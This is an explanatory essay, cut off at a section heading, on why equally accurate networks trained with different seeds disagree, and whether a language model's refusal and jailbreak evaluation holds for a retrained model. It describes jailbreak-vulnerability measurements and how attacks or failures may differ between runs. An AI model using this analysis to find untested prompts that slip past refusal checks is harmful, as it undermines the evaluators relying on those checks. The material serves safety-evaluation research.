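# Disagreement Among Equally Accurate Networks and Whether a Safety Evaluation Carries Over to Another Training Seed

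## What a safety evaluation tests, and why a second training run raises a question

Two neural networks trained with the same architecture, data and settings but different random seeds can reach almost the same test score, yet they will usually answer some questions differently. Statisticians described this effect a quarter of a century ago. It matters little for many purposes, because either network gives a good average result. It matters more for safety evaluations. A laboratory may check that a language model refuses to help build a weapon, but the check examines only one trained model, and readers of the result often want to know whether other models trained the same way, including the next one, would also refuse.

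### How training produces a model

A neural network consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The final weights result from these adjustments, and nobody writes them by hand.

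The training program draws the weights' starting values at random and shuffles the order of the examples. Both steps use a random number generator whose entire output is determined by one starting number, the *seed*. The number itself has no meaning. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared five seeds on 13 language tasks, including 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky, and found that no seed did consistently better. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts a developer's choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Its example of an arbitrary choice is the seed, because a developer can learn the seed's effect only by training the model.

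The *training recipe* is everything else developers decide before training starts: the data, the architecture, the settings and the sequence of stages. A *run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of one run at one moment.

Repeating a training run with the same seed can still produce a different model. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order of those additions can vary, which causes tiny rounding differences. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model twice from its original seed, with bit-for-bit identical starting weights each time. The new models differed from the original nearly as much as models trained from a different seed would have.

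Language models are trained in two phases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, *pretraining*, as learning from billions or trillions of examples of text or other content, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a *base model*, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but hasn't been trained specifically as an assistant. *Post-training* then shapes the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples, which can include harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't.

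Each phase has its own seed. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, because post-training inherits its starting weights from the base model. Some fine-tuning methods add new weights to the inherited ones, and the seed then sets their starting values too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, the seed affects both the order of the examples and these starting values. Two models from one recipe can therefore share a base model but have separate post-training, or they can be trained separately from the first step. The distinction matters for reading the experiments because many laboratories can afford to repeat post-training but mostly can't afford to repeat pretraining.

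### What a safety evaluation consists of

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. Nine countries and the European Union work on shared testing methods through NAAIMES. The guidance mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but safety evaluations have much the same parts. They need prompts, the model's answers, someone or something to judge those answers, and a standard the result has to meet.

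The experiment by Chang and colleagues illustrates the first three. Their main prompt set holds 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's training to refuse. They collected 20 answers to each prompt from every model, because a language model picks its words partly at random, and the same weights can refuse a request once and comply the next time. NAAIMES likewise advise several trials per item, and warn that answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that is supposed to switch the random choice off. This variation is separate from the effect of the training seed. It arises within one set of weights, and more samples average it away, but they can't show what another training run would have done.

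The judge is usually a second language model, since no team can read tens of thousands of answers. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that labels each answer as a refusal or not, and measured a model's vulnerability to each prompt by its share of non-refusals. A judge's errors can be large. By WildGuard's labels, the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but an audit lowered the estimate to 28% because WildGuard had labeled many refusals as non-refusals. For this reason, NAAIMES recommend checking any such judge against human labels on a representative sample.

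A research experiment can end with a measurement, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a pass mark. This may be a number, such as a minimum refusal rate, or a description that experts apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a description. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It chose its safeguards based on that judgment.

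A safety evaluation tests one checkpoint. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and evaluates the final ones unless the system card specifies otherwise. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a test of the weights without the safeguards applies to both products. If Anthropic ran the same training again, the test results would not automatically apply to the new model.

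### Many models with one score

The oldest evidence that a second training run might differ from the first comes from statistics. Leo Breiman (2001) described a situation in data analysis in which many different equations fit the same data about equally well. He named it after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 candidates, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. One may use variables 3 and 12 while another uses neither.

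Breiman found the same with a neural network. He trained it 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time with new random starting weights, as researchers now do by changing the seed. The runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test set.

Breiman was worried about explanation. If many equations fit the data equally well, an analyst who picks one and reads off which variables matter may be describing an accident of that choice. Rudin (2025) restates the point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, saying that people who model how data came about could not determine which model had generated the data. This point alone is not enough for safety, since two networks may compute the same answer by different routes. Internal differences become a problem for an evaluation when they lead to different behaviour.

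D'Amour (2021) makes that link in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment written for the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper. D'Amour and 39 colleagues had trained sets of image classifiers, medical models and language systems whose members usually differed only in their random starting weights. Within each set, the test scores were nearly identical. Scores varied substantially more, sometimes by a factor of ten, on "stress tests" of properties that the ordinary test did not cover, such as accuracy on pixelated images. The group called this problem *underspecification* because the data and the test had left those properties undetermined. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, adopted Breiman's word more directly, calling the collection of near-optimal models a *Rashomon set*.

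### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

An evaluation report can move from a claim about one checkpoint ("these weights refuse") to a claim about a training recipe ("models trained this way refuse") without anyone noticing, because the two sound alike.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for language research, using the terms "artifact" and "procedure". By then, thousands of papers had reported on BERT, an early language model from Google, and most published results were based on a few released checkpoints. Such results hold for the checkpoint tested, but it is harder to tell whether they hold for BERT's architecture and data in general. The group therefore pretrained and released 25 new copies that differed in starting weights and data order.

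Seed disagreement does not affect the first claim. If a developer tests a checkpoint and deploys that same checkpoint, users will never interact with the model from another run, even if it would have answered some prompts differently. The evaluation may still mislead for reasons unrelated to seeds, such as a narrow set of prompts, a poor judge, or a difference between the tested and deployed weights. Companies that serve a model sometimes compress its weights to save computation, and this can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores (NAAIMES).

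The second claim needs more care, starting with what it means. Sellam and colleagues give a definition. Let *L*(*s*) be the score of the model that seed *s* produces. The score of the recipe is then the average over all seeds,

θ = E[*L*(*S*)],

and the mean score of several runs estimates it. One can ask whether θ lies above a chosen threshold, and how sure the estimate makes us. A single run gives an estimate too, namely its own score, but no information at all about how far other runs scatter around it.

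The average across training runs may be the wrong summary for safety. If three runs of one recipe refuse 99%, 99% and 90% of harmful requests, their average is 96%. That is above a pass mark of 95%, but the third run fails. Someone who will train and release a single new model would rather know the chance that it passes.

Two training runs with similar refusal rates can also fail on different prompts. Suppose one run refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a second refuses 965, so both pass a 95% threshold. The two runs differ on only 5 prompts if the second fails on every prompt that the first fails on, but on 65 if they have no failures in common. A regulator who cares about the rate can accept either case, but if the failures don't overlap, a security team that built filters around the first run's 30 known failures would have guarded against none of the second run's.

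A released model may also be unrepresentative of its training recipe because of how it was selected. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If they discard checkpoints that fail, the released model's score will tend to be better than what the recipe usually produces.

Seed disagreement therefore casts doubt on the recipe claim and every inference that relies on it. Developers rely on it when they retrain a model on corrected data and carry over the old safety results, as do researchers who conclude from one model that a training method makes models honest. Companies and regulators make similar inferences.

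### The argument in premises

The case for doubting that a safety result carries over to another run goes as follows.

1. Equal accuracy on a test leaves some of a model's behaviour open.
2. The seed settles part of what is open.
3. Safety behaviour is among the things it settles.
4. Therefore a safety evaluation that one run passes may not hold for the next run of the same recipe.

The first premise is partly mathematical, because two models' error rates limit how much they can disagree. Breiman's equations and networks are examples of the premise, and hardly anyone disputes it.

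The second calls for experiments that retrain a model and change only the seed. Zhou and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning one pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 94.78% of the questions on average, so two models with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on about one question in nineteen. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, agreement was much lower, at 67.6%, but accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 13 points. The COPA result shows that the seed matters, but it is poor evidence about equally accurate models.

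The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which does not follow from the first two. Safety training targets refusals directly, with many examples, and developers test for them. The training recipe may therefore determine whether a model refuses, at least for blunt requests. Runs probably have more room to differ on unusual prompts, which neither the training examples nor the tests cover well. The evidence has to come from language models that researchers taught to refuse and then trained again, and it is recent. Chang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, note that none of the earlier studies of repeated pretraining included such a model. Honesty raises the same question. Some tests for lying rely on a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and a probe that works on one run may not work on the next.

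Whether a retrained model would still pass depends on the first run's passing margin and on how much scores vary between seeds. A run that passed by a wide margin can lose a few points in retraining and still pass, but if it only just passed, ordinary variation between seeds can be enough to make the retrained model fail. Settling the question for a given training recipe requires measuring both, and testing a single checkpoint measures only the margin.

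## How much equally accurate models can disagree

Two models that each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly can disagree on at most 10% of them, because they disagree only where exactly one is wrong. Lower error rates reduce this maximum. How strongly the first premise of the argument supports a doubt about safety depends on this maximum and on how close retrained models come to it.

### Two models

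Take a set of inputs with yes-or-no labels. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of inputs that the first and second model get wrong, and let *b* be the share that both get wrong. The first model is alone in its error on *e*₁ − *b* of the inputs, and the second on *e*₂ − *b*. Everywhere else they agree, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question have given the same wrong answer. The disagreement rate is therefore

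*D* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

Suppose both models have an error rate of 5%. They disagree on at most 10% of inputs, and they reach that maximum when they have no errors in common. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs and the disagreement rate is 9.5%. If both fail on the same 3% of inputs, the disagreement rate is 4%, and if all their errors are on the same inputs, it is zero. An ordinary test report gives *e*₁ and *e*₂ but not *b*, which can only be measured by comparing the two models' answers one by one.

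With more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. This can raise their disagreement rate, but not above *e*₁ + *e*₂, the sum of their error rates.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If two models each fail on 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts, they can differ on anywhere from 0 prompts, if they fail on the same 20, to 40, if their failures don't overlap. If the failures were independent, the models would share only 0.4 failures on average, so they would differ on almost 40 prompts. Disagreement can't exceed 4%, but that low ceiling still allows the two models to fail on entirely different prompts.

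### The whole set of near-optimal models

A training recipe can produce far more than two models, and the Rashomon set is one way to describe the range. Let *F* be a class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, let *L*(*f*) be the loss of model *f*, and let *L*\* be the lowest loss in the class. The Rashomon set with tolerance ε is

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }.

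Fisher and colleagues measure the tolerance relative to a reference model instead of the best one. The reference can be any rule already in use, such as an emergency room's flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries. They also distinguish the set defined by expected loss in the whole population from the set defined by loss in a particular sample, which is the only one researchers can compute.

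Researchers choose the tolerance, and a larger one admits more models. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) suggest basing it on the statistical uncertainty of the test, which usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* test examples. Two models then count as "equally good" when the difference in their measured performance is within that uncertainty, so testing on more examples makes the set of equally good models smaller.

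Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of how much the models in such a set conflict. Both start from a baseline model *h*₀, the one a developer would deploy. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline:

α = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *h* in *R*(ε) of 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

The bracket equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they match. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set:

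δ = max over *h* in *R*(ε) of (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity counts every input on which at least one model contradicts the baseline, and that model can be different for each input. Discrepancy counts only the contradictions from the single model that contradicts the baseline most often, so it is never larger than ambiguity.

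A small example from Marx and colleagues shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. They place 100 data points in four groups of 25 and find four linear classifiers that tie for the best accuracy. Each misclassifies a different group, so each has an error rate of 25%. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, the most that the two-model identity allows, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because every point gets conflicting predictions from some pair of classifiers.

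The identity limits discrepancy in general. A competing model's error is at most ε above the baseline's, so the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree is at most twice the baseline's error, plus ε. Ambiguity has no such limit. If fifty models, each 98% accurate, fail on non-overlapping sets of inputs, then every input has a model that fails on it.

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity on eight real datasets about people in the US criminal justice system, where the task was to predict rearrest or failure to appear in court. They used linear classifiers, for which ambiguity can be computed exactly. For each person, they searched for the most accurate classifier that would reverse that person's prediction, then checked whether it fell within the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point of error, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets.

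In the best-known of them, built from records of defendants scored by the commercial risk tool COMPAS, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. On people held out from training, switching from the baseline to the replacement model behind the 17% reversed 15.1% of predictions, or about one in seven, while the error rate rose only from 33.4% to 34.5%.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to safety-trained language models. The baselines were wrong about a third of the time, so similarly accurate models could disagree with them on many predictions. For COMPAS, the ceiling on discrepancy was 66%, and the actual value was about a quarter of that. For a model that fails on 2% of harmful prompts, the ceiling is only 5% when the models compared with it are at most one percentage point worse.

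### Measuring disagreement in probabilities

Ambiguity and discrepancy count reversed answers, so they treat a near-tie like a sharp conflict. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%. Their answers differ, although the models hardly do. Hsu and Calmon designed *Rashomon capacity* to compare the probabilities themselves. For an input *x* it is

*m*(*x*) = 2^*C*(*x*), with *C*(*x*) = max over *P* of min over *q* of E[KL(*h*(*x*) ‖ *q*)].

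Here *h*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, and *P* is a set of weights on the models in the Rashomon set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any given weights, the models' spread is the average distance of their outputs from *q*, the distribution closest to those outputs on average. *C* is the largest spread that any choice of weights can give. The name comes from information theory, where the same quantity is the capacity of a communication channel.

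Capacity ranges from 1, when all models give identical probabilities, to the number of possible answers, when each answer gets 100% from some model. For the near-tie, it is barely above 1. Hsu and Calmon also give an example in which one model assigns 85% to the first of two answers and another assigns it 10%. The capacity is then about 1.37, which seems low for models that so clearly favor opposite answers. They acknowledge that capacity can look small even when the probabilities vary significantly, and recommend reporting disagreement in both probabilities and final answers.

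They also proved that, for any one input, the full capacity can be captured with at most as many models as there are possible answers. If a response either refuses or complies, two models are enough. Finding them is difficult because the pair that differs most on one prompt may agree on the next.

### The worst case and the models that training reaches

The Rashomon set includes every model in the class with a low enough loss, whether or not any training run would produce it. Ambiguity and discrepancy over the full set therefore describe a worst case. Training with a new seed instead gives one of the models that the training recipe can produce, and some of these are much more likely than others.

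In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call the near-optimal models in a pool of actual training runs the *empirical Rashomon set*. Computing the exact set is generally intractable for neural networks, so there is little alternative to using such a pool. They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, or only the random pattern of units switched off during training (dropout). New starting weights often led to more conflicting predictions than changes in data order or dropout, even though fewer of the resulting models were near-optimal, so the number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ.

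Equally accurate models can disagree much more in the worst case than in a pool of trained models. When Marx and colleagues replaced their exact search on the COMPAS data with 1,100 models from a standard statistics package, varying only the penalties used in fitting, ambiguity fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%. Hsu and Calmon similarly found higher capacity in neural networks with a deliberate search than with 100 networks trained from different random starting weights. The search adjusts a trained network's weights to raise the probability of a chosen answer until the loss exceeds the tolerance.

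Small pools don't always miss so much. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares a small pool with about two million models from TreeFarms, a program that enumerates decision trees, and reports closely matching ambiguity for the two. It attributes the success of small pools to their diversity, which came from varying both the data and the model's parameters. An experiment that changes only the seed has less diversity of this kind.

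If a developer retrains once with a fresh seed and changes nothing else, the typical difference between runs is the relevant figure, and the worst case is too pessimistic. The worst case becomes relevant when someone can search for a model with a particular property. Cavus (2026) warns in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* that an interested party could choose among equally accurate credit models to change the decision on a particular applicant while still passing an audit of overall performance.

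### When disagreement equals error

Two runs that each have an error rate of *e* can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2*e*. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this fraction tends to be about *e* for image classifiers.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed with each other on 30.7% of test pictures. For networks that differed only in data order, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The researchers had expected much less disagreement, since the networks had all learned from the same pictures.

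They explain the match by *calibration*, which here is a property of the runs together. For each input, let *q* be the share of all possible runs that answer "yes". The runs are calibrated if, among the inputs with a given *q*, the correct answer is "yes" for a fraction *q* of them. For example, among inputs where 90% of runs answer "yes", "yes" should be correct 90% of the time.

When there are only two possible answers, the proof starts with the inputs that share a particular *q*. Two runs drawn at random disagree if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The correct answer is "yes" on a fraction *q* of these inputs, where a run is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and "no" on the rest, where a run is wrong with probability *q*. The expected error is therefore also 2*q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 90%, for example, both are 18%. Since they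 match at every value of *q*, expected disagreement equals expected error over all inputs.

By the two-model identity, if *D* = *e*, then *b* = *e*/2, so on average half of one run's errors recur in the next. Two runs that each fail on 20 prompts would share about 10 of those failures.

The result depends on the calibration condition, and Jiang and colleagues don't have a theory of when that condition holds. They did prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error can't exceed a measure of calibration error. In the experiment with different starting weights, the gap was 3 percentage points and this limit was almost 10.

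Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using the theorem is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for that data, and anyone who has those answers can measure the error directly. One also can't assume that calibration carries over. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source in the same categories. They found that calibration worsened on both datasets as they included inputs with more disagreement, and that it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was a useful warning sign even where the theorem didn't explain the relationship.

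Calibrating each model separately doesn't guarantee that the models will agree. On nine credit datasets, Cavus found that adjusting predicted probabilities made the decisions of badly calibrated models more consistent but could increase disagreement among models that were already well calibrated.

The calibration condition is even harder to meet on refusal tests. If every prompt in a test is harmful, refusing is always correct. Refusing is then correct for all the prompts that 90% of runs refuse, whereas calibration in the sense above requires it to be correct for only 90% of them. Jiang and colleagues also prove their result under a weaker condition that averages over the possible answers, and the runs could meet it on such a test. But for every nine prompts that 90% of runs refuse, there would have to be one that 90% of runs answer, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would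 produce that ratio.

Without it, a 2% failure rate is compatible with very different amounts of disagreement. If every prompt gets through in 2% of runs, two runs disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of prompts, nearly twice the failure rate. If the same 20 prompts out of 1,000 get through in every run, the runs never disagree. The theorem doesn't show which case is closer to the truth for language models.

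### Stable scores with unstable answers

Runs can disagree on many inputs and still have almost the same true accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), which trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at the longest training length it studied. The most accurate run scored 1.4 percentage points higher on the test set than the least accurate. To check whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the second. Most of the apparent difference in accuracy was therefore due to which pictures happened to be in the test set.

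A fully trained network's errors on different pictures are nearly independent across runs, so random differences between runs tend to average out over many pictures. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the comparison with 10,000 runs per setting of a much faster training method and found that the variance in true accuracy was at least five times smaller.

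Under independence, the expected disagreement rate *D* also determines how much scores vary between runs. For *n* yes-or-no inputs, the standard deviation of the score is √(*D*/(2*n*)). If runs disagree on 2% of 1,000 harmful prompts, their refusal rates would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. If the training recipe averages 98% refusal, a retrained model would very probably pass a 97% threshold, although it would fail on a partly different set of prompts.

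This is a reason to expect a refusal rate to carry over, at least on prompts like those in the test. But Jordan found that true accuracy did vary substantially between runs when training was unstable, as it was when fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Both conditions could affect a safety evaluation, since developers fine-tune models to refuse and users send prompts unlike those in the training data. Failures on related prompts may also be less independent than errors on unrelated photographs. If a jailbreak technique works on a particular run, it may work with many requests, and the refusal rate would then vary more between runs than the formula suggests.

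### What passing a safety test adds

So far the Rashomon set has contained models with similar loss, and a developer who also requires a safety test accepts fewer of them. Ganesh and colleagues define Rashomon sets with several performance requirements at once, which makes room for such a test. Let *s*(*f*) be the share of harmful prompts on which model *f* fails and τ the largest share that the developer allows. The smaller set is

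*R*(ε, τ) = { *f* in *R*(ε) : *s*(*f*) ≤ τ }.

With the baseline fixed, removing models from the set cannot increase ambiguity or discrepancy, since both take a maximum over the set. Any two models that pass can disagree on at most 2τ of the tested prompts, which is 4% for a pass mark of 98%. This bound requires no assumptions about how the models were produced, their seeds or their calibration.

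However, the guarantee applies only to models in the smaller set, and a retrained model belongs to that set only if it passes the test too. A developer who reuses the first run's result hasn't tested the second run, and can say only that it is probably in the set, based on evidence such as Jordan's that scores are stable.

Even when both runs pass, the limit on their disagreement applies to the test as a whole and may not hold within a particular part of it. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about forecasting models. A requirement on total loss limits a model's overall error but doesn't control where the errors fall. If each input has a yes-or-no answer and a category makes up a share *w* of the test, two models with overall error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ can disagree on up to a fraction (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/*w* of that category, or on all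 of it if this exceeds 1.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 harmful prompts are in Welsh. Two models that each fail on 20 prompts could fail only on Welsh ones, the first model on 20 of them and the second on the other 20. Both would score 98% but disagree on every Welsh prompt. A separate pass mark for each category would rule this out, but only for the categories the developer thought to include.

The formula allows more disagreement as *w* shrinks. For a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain, *w* is zero and the formula sets no limit. Two models could both refuse every tested prompt and disagree on every prompt of a new kind. The match between disagreement and error isn't a reliable guide there either. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on others. The match held approximately for many combinations, but even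 networks pretrained on a large image collection departed from it when they went from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far retrained models diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

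## Retrained classifiers: equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

In one of the first such experiments on a real language task, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights. Between runs they changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. The 100 models scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on one type of simple sentence ranged from zero to about two thirds.

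### One hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy and colleagues trained the 100 models on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and tested them on 9,815 more pairs of the same kind. The models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

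On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Their disagreement rate of 6.9% is less than half their error rate of about 16%, so disagreement doesn't match error here as it did for Jiang and colleagues. This may be because all 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, which already contained most of the models' information about language.

The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. A model that relies on it will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these subject-object swaps, where guessing would have scored 50%, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

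Other results on HANS were similar in every run. No model scored above 4% on passive sentences, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer by treating "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers". Every model scored above 90% in most categories where the shortcut gives the right answer. Someone who tested a single run could therefore have predicted that the others would fail on passives, but would have learned little about how they handle swaps.

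### Underspecification

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training loss has many equally attractive local minima, so that the starting weights and data order easily change which one a run reaches. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a more general idea, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution.

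"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives its simplest example using an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*d*, where β is the transmission rate and *d* is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and *d* separately, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections can match the counts as well as a slower-spreading one with long infections. In a simulation, two such fits matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fit that the procedure returned depended on the starting value for *d*.

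Models can also fail on new data because the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. When the data cause the failure in this way, every run should fail alike, whereas underspecification leads to different failures in different runs. The passives in HANS look like a problem with the data, and the subject-object swaps look like underspecification.

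D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested retrained models and checked whether the stress-test scores varied widely, whether the ordinary test score predicted them, and whether the differences were more than noise.

In one case, image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the photographs in ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger network, Big Transfer, from one checkpoint pretrained on another image collection. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

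| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied more than twenty times as much between runs on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and runs that did well on one type of damage were not reliably better on another. The variation between runs depended on the stress test, and changes in brightness produced almost none.

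Disagreement on individual pictures rose too. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures, and two copies of Big Transfer disagreed on 6.4% and 25.3%. Much of this increase comes from the larger number of errors. For ResNet-50, the disagreement rate was about two thirds of the error rate on both sets.

Another case concerned gender stereotypes in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five base models 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, working out which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. In the stress test, each sentence identified one of the two people by profession, and its wording determined the answer regardless of the pronoun's gender. The researchers measured how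 much switching the pronoun's gender changed the probability each model gave to that person, then correlated this change, across professions, with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

A model that ignored gender would have a correlation of about zero. These models' correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than earlier research had found between different types of models (0.31 to 0.55). On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, they ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's accuracy was barely related to how stereotyped it was. Models fine-tuned from the same base model tended to have similar correlations, especially on the pronoun task, so the pretraining seed partly determined the result.

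The group also repeated the HANS experiment with these five base models and found that the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both affected the scores. They concluded that stress test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms".

Their medical evidence is more mixed. They fine-tuned a detector of diabetic eye disease ten times and tested it on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between runs on these images than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images would not fully explain the difference. A skin-condition classifier's accuracy seemed to vary more within particular skin types than overall. But for three of the four skin types they checked, they saw similar variation when they assigned the pictures to groups at random. The fourth had a *p*-value of 0.03, which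 is weak evidence for one of four results.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed an attack on a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. An attacker who knows those weights can find a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples the network's error. The same shift hardly affects a network with different random weights, even though both networks have the same error on unshifted inputs and the second is vulnerable to a different shift. If jailbreaks worked the same way, an attack developed against a model from one training run could fail on a model from another.

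Developers can reduce underspecification by adding requirements, such as a safety test. This doesn't have to make the model less accurate, because some of the equally accurate models may already meet those requirements.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

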